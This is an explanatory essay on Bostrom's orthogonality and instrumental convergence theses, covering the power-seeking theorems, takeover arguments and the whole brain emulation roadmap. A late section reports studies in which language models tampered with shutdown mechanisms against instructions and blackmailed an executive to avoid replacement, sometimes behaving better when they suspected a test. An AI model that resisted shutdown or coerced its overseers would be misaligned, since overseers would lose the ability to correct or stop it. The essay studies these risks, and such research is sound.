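Dung argues that even the strongest internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. Strong internalists usually accept that an ethics professor could give excellent moral advice and feel no pull to follow any of it. They deny only that the professor is sincerely making moral judgments. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but denying that its moral judgment was genuine would not prevent the deaths.

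Some writers still expect moral realism to help. *Against Coercion* (2026) says humans and AI have "a decent chance" of agreeing on moral values if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are. The paper isn't certain, because what these truths are and how anyone discovers them remain open questions. It also notes that if an AI were a genuine moral agent, it would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

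People might well not want a machine to act on the true morality. As Häggström recalls, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* considers what would happen if the true morality were to maximize pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral machine would have strong reasons to replace them with something more efficient. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and nearly everything else is used to produce pleasure.

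Häggström concludes that the possibility of an objective morality reduces the risk but does not remove it. Suppose someone would otherwise put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, but thinks there is a one in five chance that any superintelligence would discover and follow a morality that protects people. Their estimate should then fall to 8 percent (0.8 × 10 percent).

He also describes a middle position, which Armstrong suggested to him. Superintelligences might tend to settle on one of several goals, rather than on almost any goal, as the orthogonality thesis allows, or on a single goal, as the Tall Order claims. Designers would then have less freedom than Bostrom's graph suggests, and would have to work out which of these goals are good and start the machine close to one of them.

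### Models trained on human text

The paperclip maximizer is a planner whose goal somebody wrote into it. Language models such as ChatGPT start by learning to predict human writing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them, because they learn human values together with human knowledge. A model asked to finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly answer that it is wrong, because that is how people write about it. Asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, it might propose new materials. Heylighen is confident that it would not propose using human bodies, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

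He also argues that a true paperclip maximizer would not work. Any real situation offers more possible actions and side effects than a computer could ever examine, and the difficulty of picking out the relevant ones is called the frame problem. Living things have many partly conflicting values, such as hunger, fear and concern for others, which direct their attention to what matters. A machine that judged everything by a single goal would lack this guidance. If it tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, sunspots, nesting birds and endless other possibilities.

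This objection to the 2012 article is weaker than Heylighen thinks. A language model with decent values is one point on Bostrom's graph, and its existence doesn't rule out the other points. The frame problem does concern what is possible, but it is a reason to doubt that an agent could calculate everything, not that it could have a single goal. A paperclip maximizer could also use rules of thumb, learning which obstacles usually matter and ignoring sunspots.

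Heylighen's argument is stronger as a forecast of how systems built from human text will behave. Even so, people write about cruelty and crime as well as condemning them, and learning to predict text is only the first stage of training. Dung points out that companies then adjust their commercial models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for some outputs and not others. Designers can choose almost any reward, as long as the system earns it often enough to learn from it. Programs trained this way to play video games have learned to exploit loopholes skillfully, collecting points by moving in circles forever without achieving anything.

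A model's good answers may also reflect its makers' choices more than any values of its own. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes the ethics people build into a machine from ethics that are the machine's own. To have its own ethics, a system would need to derive moral principles for itself, intend to act on them and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu does not think current language models can derive their own principles, and attributes the values they express to engineers' choices about data and training. If so, engineers who made different choices could produce a model with different values, much as Bostrom would expect.

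The Gradient's 2026 essay *After Orthogonality* rejects the idea of final goals. It argues that rational people fit their actions to practices rather than to final goals, and that rational AIs should do the same. A practice is a network of actions together with standards for judging them. If this is right about people, the final-goals axis of Bostrom's graph leaves out the best kind of agent. But the essay also advises against building machines with final goals, and that advice would have little point if nobody could build them.

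The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that the ability to respond to evidence and the ability to respond to moral considerations may develop together, so that removing one would seriously damage the other. This possibility matters more for predicting real systems. Heylighen similarly expects that forcing a single goal on a language model would make it less intelligent. Dung replies that Railton's idea is compatible with the thesis as Bostrom states it, since even a very unlikely pairing of intelligence and goals is possible. But he grants that the case for catastrophe would be undermined if superintelligent systems nearly always turned out moral. The game-playing programs became very skilled at pursuing worthless rewards, but each had only one small environment to master. Dung leaves open whether training with just any reward could also produce the broad real-world ability that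 a superintelligence would need.

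## The instrumental convergence thesis: why different goals may lead to the same behavior

Even if a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, some of its behavior might be predictable, because very different goals often require the same things. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to win an election both need money. Bostrom made this idea the second thesis of "The Superintelligent Will" and credited it to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

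### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. His main example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In a ten-minute conference summary, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that such a robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Because the robot can't play chess while switched off, it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't hate anyone or fear death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while people at some of his lectures had stood up and screamed.

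Omohundro's longer argument came from economics. Suppose you would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. You could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without reaching anywhere you like better. Competition and natural selection create pressure to fix such inconsistencies, but only those that somebody is currently exploiting. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to look for every possible weakness in itself and remove those it could fix without too much effort. It would end up with a clear utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, and would then protect both that function and itself, and gather resources.

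Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) compares them to the drives of humans and animals. Bostrom avoided the word because a human drive is a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist, and a machine's instrumental goals need not work that way. Many people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file them.

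### What the thesis claims

According to Bostrom's 2012 thesis, some instrumental goals are "convergent", meaning that reaching them would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these instrumental goals.

The instrumental convergence thesis combines a claim about what would be useful to agents with a claim about what they will do. In *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Gallow separates the two and denies that agents will pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take time he would rather spend on other things and would probably fail. Suppose that owning some resource would raise an agent's chance of success from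 50 to 60 percent, but the effort of getting it would lower that chance by 15 percentage points. The agent would end up with a 45 percent chance, so it should not pursue the resource, even though having it would be useful.

Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognizing what would help them. This makes them more likely to pursue it, but they may still decide not to, since they will also be better at recognizing the costs. Some people reply that these costs would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should hesitate to assume that an unknown mind would find the costs low.

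The article gives five categories of convergent goals, each with exceptions that short summaries often leave out.

### Self-preservation

If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. Bostrom points out that this gives the agent a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life.

An agent has an instrumental reason to preserve itself only to the extent that its survival helps achieve its goal. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular copy, and if an equally capable successor would pursue the same goal, the original has little to gain by resisting replacement. An agent also has no instrumental reason to keep existing after its whole task ends.

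### Goal-content integrity

An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. For software, Bostrom considers preserving goals more fundamental than survival. Advanced programs might exchange memories, skills and even personalities, and a goal might persist through these exchanges even if no individual did.

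The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which a sensible agent revises whenever it learns something. Bostrom also gives four reasons why an agent might change a final goal:

- **Social signaling.** An agent might miss out on deals because nobody trusts it. If others can inspect its goals, it could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and show them that it has done so.
- **Social preferences.** Others may care what goals the agent has, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
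- **Preferences about its own goals.** It may want to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion, for example.
- **Storage costs.** If part of a complicated goal will almost never affect a decision, deleting it may save more than it loses.

Omohundro had already described versions of three of these. His example of signaling, which he credited to Carl Shulman, was an agent that makes itself want revenge, even when revenge would harm it, to deter others from attacking it.

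People often let their goals change. Someone deciding to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, though they don't yet care about it and may not even like children. Bostrom suggests that such people may already value becoming a parent, including the change in goals that comes with it, or may not know exactly what their final goals are.

### Cognitive enhancement

Better reasoning and more information usually lead to better decisions. Suppose an agent may open only one of two boxes, and one of them contains 100 paperclips. If it has to guess, it will get 50 paperclips on average. If it can find out which box is full, it gets all 100, so the information is worth 50 paperclips. If finding out meant giving up 60 paperclips, the agent would do better to guess.

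Bostrom is more cautious here than Omohundro, who expected machines to remove nearly all their irrationalities. An agent might think there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 percent chance of no rain. A bookmaker could then sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if it rains and the other if it doesn't. The agent would spend $1.20 to get back $1. But if it never meets a bookmaker like this, or never bets, correcting the inconsistency may not be worth the effort.

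An agent might also rely on expert advice instead of improving its own cognition, or have reasons to avoid knowing something. Cognitive ability can also become less useful. The young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. Bostrom thinks cognitive enhancement would matter most to an agent with nearly unlimited goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, because being first might let it shape the whole future.

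### Technological perfection

Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs. More efficient algorithms could make a program run faster, and an agent that wants to build things could use less material and energy.

Bostrom counts a technology as an improvement only relative to a particular agent's goals and situation. Mechanical looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers had good reasons to oppose them, since the looms threatened to make their skills worthless.

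His strongest case is a "singleton", an agent that has no serious rivals and can decide what happens everywhere. It would probably want advanced manufacturing and self-copying spacecraft. But it might choose not to develop some technologies because they would take too many resources, because it had promised not to, or because it feared they would threaten its stability. A world government, for instance, might decide against an invention that would make rebellion easier.

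### Resource acquisition

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could still have reason to gather resources once it had enough computers to run on. People often gather more than they need because it brings them status, friends or mates. A superintelligence without a social life would lack those motives, but if it were technologically mature, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything it valued, as well as backup copies and defenses.

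Once an agent had built one spacecraft able to copy itself, it could expand to each further star system using very few additional resources. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to protect the planet or to calculate better ways of running it. Discounting the future would not necessarily stop the expansion. If a probe launched in 100 million years would bring in more resources than it used, discounting would shrink the value of both by the same factor.

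This doesn't apply to agents that lack such technology, which might waste what they have by trying to expand. It also may not apply to agents with equally powerful rivals, who may already have claimed everything within reach. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how the possibility of unseen competitors would affect a superintelligence's choices.

### An agent that wants only 32 paperclips

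Even a modest goal may not remove the danger. In a note, Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it still cannot be absolutely certain that it counted correctly and that every paperclip meets the specifications.

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, that the agent starts out 99.9 percent sure, and that each inspection and repair removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt:

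1. The first inspection reduces the chance of failure from 0.001 to 0.0001, a gain of 0.0009.
2. The second reduces it to 0.00001, a gain of 0.00009.
3. The third gains 0.000009, and so on, without ever reaching zero.

If inspections have no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, each one is worth making. The agent could keep building better instruments and gathering more resources to run them.

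Now suppose each inspection lowers the agent's utility by 0.0001. The first is still worth making, but the second is not, so the agent stops. Bostrom himself says the agent continues only if there is "no relevant cost". By contrast, Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Inventing new technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk. Both goals look small, but the milk goal has a built-in reason to stop. A designer would therefore need to check whether a goal penalizes further effort, since a small target alone doesn't.

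### The argument for danger

Bostrom combines the two theses at the end of the article. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A superintelligence could have a final goal that gives no weight to human welfare, such as calculating digits of pi.
2. In many situations, such an agent would have instrumental reasons to gather unlimited resources and remove threats to itself and its goal.
3. Human bodies and their surroundings are made of usable matter, and people might try to switch the agent off or change it.
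4. So the agent would have reasons to harm people whenever it expected to calculate more digits that way.

The agent might help people while it needed them. But Bostrom writes that if its situation changed so that destroying humanity would produce more digits, its behavior would "instantly take a sinister turn". Years of cooperation would therefore not prove that its final goals were good.

Bostrom's 2012 article reaches a fairly modest conclusion, that nobody should assume a superintelligence with a strange goal would leave people alone. In *Superintelligence*, he went further and saw the outlines of an argument that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome". That argument needs several more premises. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six that would have to be true by 2070, and *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) reproduces his list. The table compares these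 premises with the 2012 article.

| Carlsmith's premise | Support in the 2012 article |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build powerful AI agents, at an affordable cost | None; Bostrom treats them as hypothetical |
| They will have strong incentives to build them | None |
| Making them safe will be much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive to use | A remark that simple goals are probably easier to build in |
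| Some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people | The main argument |
| This will grow until humanity has lost all power | A remark that superintelligence might bring extreme power |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | None |

If someone thought each of the six premises 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. A strong case for one premise cannot establish the conclusion, though even a much lower probability would be a good reason for caution.

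Thorstad doubts the power-seeking premise too. He gives the example that money is useful to him and he wants it, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that to predict catastrophe, one has to show that many agents would permanently disempower humanity to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar doubt. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, partly because it may care a little about their people.

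The objection applies to the step from Bostrom's imaginary pi calculator to the systems that people are likely to build, but not to the calculator itself, which has no other goals to limit what it does.

### Does the mathematics prove it?

Later researchers tried to prove theorems instead of relying on examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes, simplified worlds in which an agent moves between a fixed number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward over time.

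A cut-down version of their main example shows how the proof works. An agent stands at a fork. One path shuts it down forever. The other leads to a room with two spots, A and B, and the agent can stay at either one forever. It cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so all that matters is where it ends up. Give the three final states rewards of 0, 5 and 10 in every possible order:

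| Shutdown | A | B | Best final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | A |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | B |

Avoiding shutdown is best in four of the six cases, even though nobody gave the agent a goal of staying on. It can reach more places if it stays on, so the best outcome is usually one of them. With 1,000 such places instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one case out of 1,001.

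The proof relies on this kind of swapping. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards for shutdown and A produces one that makes staying on best. Reward functions that favor shutdown therefore cannot outnumber those that favor staying on, and the second spot in the room adds more that favor staying on.

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the best average reward an agent could expect from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, while the room has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random numbers. Their full example has another room, where the agent can stay at one spot but can visit the other only every second turn. For a very patient agent, this room's power is 7/12, between the other two values. They apply the same reasoning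 to the video game *Pac-Man*. Most reward functions are nothing like the game's real scoring system, but under most of them it is still best not to die immediately, because a living player can reach thousands of other final states.

The results have several limits, most of which Turner and colleagues state themselves:

- They apply to agents that choose perfectly in a finite world that they can fully observe.
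- Patience matters. An agent that cares only about its very next reward is as likely to enter the worse room as the better one.
- Power and optimal behavior can come apart. In one of their examples, an action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 instead of 2/3, but it is the best choice for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.
- "Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, counted equally, and designers do not choose reward functions at random.

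Turner and colleagues respond to the last point by arguing that it may be hard to find a reward function without bad incentives. That is plausible, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorem does not prove. They also state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power.

Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the requirement that decision-makers choose perfectly in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a decision-maker retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as its reward function, redirects it toward different outcomes. If more of those outcomes require power than don't, most settings will lead it to seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that this prediction holds for a trained system only insofar as the system actually optimizes the reward function used to train it.

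Thorstad questions that condition. Training changes a system so that it earns more reward, but the resulting system may pursue something else or not optimize anything. Like Müller and Cannon, he finds it odd to imagine a machine clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider reasons against doing so. A tendency to avoid shutdown matters most if the machine is already doing something dangerous, because it would make the machine harder to stop. That tendency would not by itself give the machine a reason to take over the world.

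Thorstad raises a related objection to an earlier model, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent drains resources from regions it doesn't care about to improve the ones it does. If people live in a neglected region, they lose everything. Thorstad points out that the designers could give that region a high weight, and the agent would then send resources there.

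### An agent with random desires

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that we should think of a superintelligence's desires as picked at random, and he still finds little convergence. He imagines an agent, Sia, and supposes that we know nothing about which possible worlds she prefers. In a single decision with no later choices, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions.

This result is weaker than it sounds because its model includes no later choices, and improving later choices is the main reason to want resources and technology.

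Gallow's cases with several stages are a better test. Suppose Sia sees five prizes, one each day, and the game ends as soon as she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favorite, there is only a one in five chance that she should take the first, so she will probably wait. In general, she tends to prefer actions that allow more choices later.

Gallow also finds some support for goal preservation. If Sia can either keep her desires and choose freely between A and B, or change her desires so that she will choose A, there are three possible results: A with her old desires, B with her old desires, and A with new ones. If each is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she will keep her desires two times out of three. Finally, he finds a slight preference for actions that leave less to chance. Sia might go against that preference by enhancing her own mind, because she could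 not be sure what she would do afterwards.

None of these tendencies amounts to seeking power, or even to staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. More possible plans begin with a round of roulette than with the safe option, so if her desires are random, Sia will probably pull the trigger. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but only weakly supports a prediction of catastrophe.

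How much Gallow's result matters depends on whether random desires are a fair model of unknown goals. Sia, his hypothetical agent, may care about any detail of the world, including how many times she has played roulette, and we cannot predict whether she likes one world from whether she likes a similar one. The goals in Bostrom's examples are more orderly. An agent that wants paperclips ranks worlds by how many they contain, and surviving and acquiring steel would usually increase that number. Gallow has shown that convergence does not follow from rationality alone. It could still be common among the kinds of goals that designers choose or that training produces, and he too calls for more empirical work on what those goals will be.

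In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions Bostrom's assumption that survival or resources would "promote" an agent's goals. He argues that this assumption needs an account of what promoting a goal means. He considers accounts based on probability and on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither kind supports the alarming conclusions.

### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

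Gallow regards goal preservation as the most plausible of the five categories, but Southan, Ward and Semler reject the usual argument for it. They argue that an agent makes no mistake in instrumental reasoning by giving up a goal, even if keeping the goal would help to achieve it.

In a critic's simplified version of one of their cases, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and leave the wall half painted. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. She therefore never seems to fail to pursue a goal she has at the time.

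The critic replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it, so pressing the button is as necessary as buying the paint.

The disagreement depends on how an agent judges the future. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for 100 days, or make 10 today and then switch to wanting cakes. If it judges the whole period by its present goal, as Häggström's paperclip maximizer does, it compares 1,000 paperclips with 10 and keeps the goal. If it instead counts a day as a failure only when it falls short of that day's goal, it loses nothing by switching.

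In an online discussion of the paper, Southan accepted that people might build machines of the first kind, perhaps because humans are like that. But he argued that this would be a fact about those machines, not something that instrumental rationality requires of every agent. Bostrom meant his thesis to apply even to very alien minds, so this objection limits it. A system designed to maximize something over the long term would still have a reason to resist changes to its goal.

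### Tests on language models

In 2025 researchers began to test whether language models would avoid being shut down or replaced. For *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of simple math problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for another problem. Several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish, even when instructed not to. In the most extreme case, this happened in 97 percent of runs.

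Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and may have misjudged which instruction mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly that allowing shutdown came first, the models they tested complied. The Palisade researchers also found that the wording made a large difference, but in their tests clearer instructions did not make every model comply.

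If ambiguity caused the behavior, the results are poor evidence of a lasting wish to survive, since rewording the instruction could remove most of that behavior. The results still resemble the chess robot example in that a system can interfere with its own shutdown merely by giving too much weight to an ordinary task.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested how 16 models from several companies responded to the threat of being replaced. In one scenario, a model managing email at a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it with a system that had different goals, and also learned a damaging secret about him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

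Anthropic's researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have been continuing a story in which the secret was an obvious plot device. But Claude Opus 4 misbehaved in about 55 percent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This difference could mean that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, or that it follows the plot more readily when the story is convincing.

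In one variation, the researchers told the models that the replacement would share their goals. By Bostrom's argument, this should remove most of the instrumental reason to resist. Most models misbehaved less often, as the thesis predicts, but nearly all still misbehaved in some runs. Instrumental reasoning about the assigned goal doesn't explain those cases well. The models may have picked up something like a final preference for survival, or been imitating the people and fictional machines in their training text.

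## The 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation

Copying a person's brain might produce a machine that already has human goals, but whether anyone could do it depends on microscopy, neuroscience and computing. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a 130-page technical report, examined that question. Bostrom later used it as a source for his 2012 and 2013 articles.

The report grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The institute invited experts in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology, and sent them a white paper, to which they suggested additions before, during and after the meeting. The 13 participants whom Sandberg and Bostrom thank include Kenneth Hayworth, who was developing a brain-slicing machine at Harvard, and the economist Robin Hanson, who had written about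 the economic effects of copyable minds. The workshop did not cover those effects or philosophical questions about the nature of mind, personal identity and ethics. Sandberg and Bostrom thought people could discuss these matters better once they knew more about the brain.

A technology nobody has built invites "handwaving", so *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* adopts a rule from the writer Nick Szabo. Anyone who designs such a technology should say which of its assumptions no laboratory has tested and propose experiments to test them. The roadmap is presented as a first draft.

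### Copying a brain without understanding it

A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal process that makes the system do it. A footnote in the roadmap gives a strict definition. Suppose a system's state x changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, so that

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t)),

where I is the input, and suppose the output depends on the state. A program with its own states and its own rule F simulates the system if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, once each state of the program is paired with a state of the system.

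Brains are probably chaotic, so even a tiny initial difference would eventually make a copy behave differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation behave as the original might have behaved with the same random disturbances.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

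Sandberg and Bostrom's main hypothesis is that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, much as someone can photocopy a page in a language they cannot read. They would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which those parts affect one another. The comparison with photocopying is imperfect because a photocopier copies every mark on the page, whether or not it matters. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that neuroscientists would need some understanding to decide which data to collect and to tell whether the copy worked.

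This approach relies on what the roadmap calls scale separation, meaning that small details don't affect behavior above a certain scale. An engineer can emulate an old computer by reproducing its logic and ignoring the electric currents in its chips. In a turbulent fluid, however, small swirls keep affecting large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones accurately without following the small ones. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation may be infeasible.

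The roadmap has a series of success criteria, from a list of the brain's parts to an emulation that resembles one particular brain more than any other. Sandberg and Bostrom then list two philosophical criteria, that the emulation is conscious and that it is the same person as the original, but do not examine them. The roadmap therefore gives no evidence that the huge numbers of emulated people in Bostrom's articles of 2003 and 2013 would be conscious.

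### How much detail is enough?

The roadmap divides possible models into eleven levels of increasing detail. Level 1 represents the brain as a few hundred modules that process information, level 2 represents it as a network of brain regions, and level 11 goes down to quantum physics. More detailed models require less understanding of what each part does but vastly more computing power.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. The institute had invited the participants to discuss how to emulate a brain, so the poll is weak evidence about what neuroscientists in general believed.

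The table gives the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at seven of the levels, and the earliest year a $1 million computer would supply it. A dollar buys ten times as much computing every 6.4 years on the slower trend, based on ordinary computers, and every 3.7 years on the faster one, based on supercomputers.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations per second | Slower trend | Faster trend |
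|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | When each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in small sections of each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of signaling chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
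| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The estimate for level 4 takes three steps:

1. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with some 10⁴ connections each, or 10¹⁵ connections.
2. Updating each connection takes 10 operations, so updating them all takes 10¹⁶.
3. The model needs 1,000 updates a second to capture the timing of the signals, which makes 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Sandberg and Bostrom's table lists 10¹⁸, so their inputs give a result ten times larger than the one they printed. At their growth rates, correcting this moves the dates for level 4 from 2042 and 2019 to about 2048 and 2023. They say exact numbers hardly matter because a tenfold error shifts a date by only about five years. That is fair here, since the dates from the two trends already differ by 23 years.

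*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concludes that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. On the faster trend in computing, a $1 million computer could run the emulation in 2033. On the slower trend, that would not happen until 2068, and only a project with $1 billion to spend would succeed before 2050, by about a year. If emulation needs level 6, even the larger budget would not be enough by mid-century on the slower trend. The prediction therefore depends on optimism about either computing progress or funding, as well as on the workshop's guess about how much detail is needed.

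### Slicing, tracing and running

Sandberg and Bostrom expected technicians to get the data by preserving a dead brain, cutting it into slices and photographing these with electron microscopes. The slices would have to be 50 nanometers thick and the images would have to show details 5 nanometers across, so a whole human brain would contain about 10²¹ blocks measuring 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers. A thousand slicing machines, each ten times faster than the best of 2008, would need three and a half years to cut up the brain. Imaging would then take nearly four more years with a thousand microscopes using a thousand beams each, if only a tenth of the brain needed full resolution.

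Software would then have to turn the pictures into a map of cells and connections. In 2008 people still did much of this by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometer. A brain of 1.4 liters contains 1.4 × 10¹⁵ cubic micrometers, so at one hour each, one person would need about 160 billion years.

Automation could solve that problem, but it might not reveal what each connection does. Some synapses, the junctions between neurons, are "silent" because they lack a particular receptor. They look the same as active ones under an electron microscope, so even a perfect picture of the wiring could misrepresent how signals travel. Chemical labels might reveal the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom called the general problem of turning images into working parameters the hardest and least understood part of the project.

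Finally, a computer would run the model. The emulated brain would need at least a simple body and surroundings, since people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental problems within days. Simulating a convincing world would take a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to emulate the brain. The emulated person might not remember the period just before the scan, because slicing preserves the brain's structure but not its ongoing activity. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that this would destroy anyone's identity, and pointed to people who recovered after their brain activity stopped temporarily when they nearly drowned in cold water.

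### A survey with little about danger

The roadmap surveys engineering problems, whereas Bostrom's articles argue from premises to a conclusion. Most of the roadmap's claims are estimates that later researchers can replace one at a time. If synapses turn out to need ten times as much computing, the projected date moves by four to six years and nothing else changes. A few assumptions matter more. For example, if no computer could reproduce what brains do, the project would fail however good the microscopes became.

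Sandberg and Bostrom also listed complications and gave each a rough likelihood. They thought it very unlikely that an emulation would have to reproduce quantum computation in the brain, a requirement that would rule out every scanning method then proposed. They thought it very likely that an emulation would have to include signaling chemicals nobody had yet discovered, but expected this to be a minor problem.

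*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* says little about danger, since it leaves social consequences aside, and it gives no probability of catastrophe. Its most important point on the subject is that society's time to prepare depends on which technology arrives last. If computers are the bottleneck, researchers will emulate larger and larger animals as hardware improves, and society will have time to prepare. If the last obstacle is interpreting scans or modeling neurons, powerful computers will already exist, and researchers could go from simple animals to humans quickly, before many people had seriously considered what to do about it.

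Sandberg and Bostrom also expected emulation and artificial intelligence to affect each other. A good enough understanding of the brain could lead to AI before emulation and remove some of the reasons for emulating brains. Powerful AI could speed up neuroscience and make emulation easier.

### Turning the roadmap into a forecast

Sandberg restated the case for emulation in "Feasibility of Whole Brain Emulation", a book chapter from a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011. In the introduction to the volume, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2012) says that reviewers assessed each paper twice, first as a long abstract without the author's name and then in full.

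The dates in the roadmap's table were only for computers. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a working paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, added the other requirements. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random many times and counts the results. Each of his 100,000 imagined futures was built as follows:

1. Pick a level of detail, most likely somewhere near level 5, and work out the computing power it needs.
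2. Pick a budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Pick a future for computer prices, in which progress eventually levels off, and find the year in which the budget buys enough computing.
4. Pick a year within the next 30 for large-scale research to begin, then add about a decade for scanning and a much more uncertain time for neuroscience.
5. Take the latest of the three arrival dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

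If emulation ever arrives, the model gives a 50 percent chance that it does so before 2064 and a 2.4 percent chance before 2040. The middle half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. In a fifth of the model's futures, computers never become good enough, and including those lowers the chance of emulation before 2064 to about 40 percent. With different data on computer prices, the median date moves to 2059, but about half of the futures never produce an emulation.

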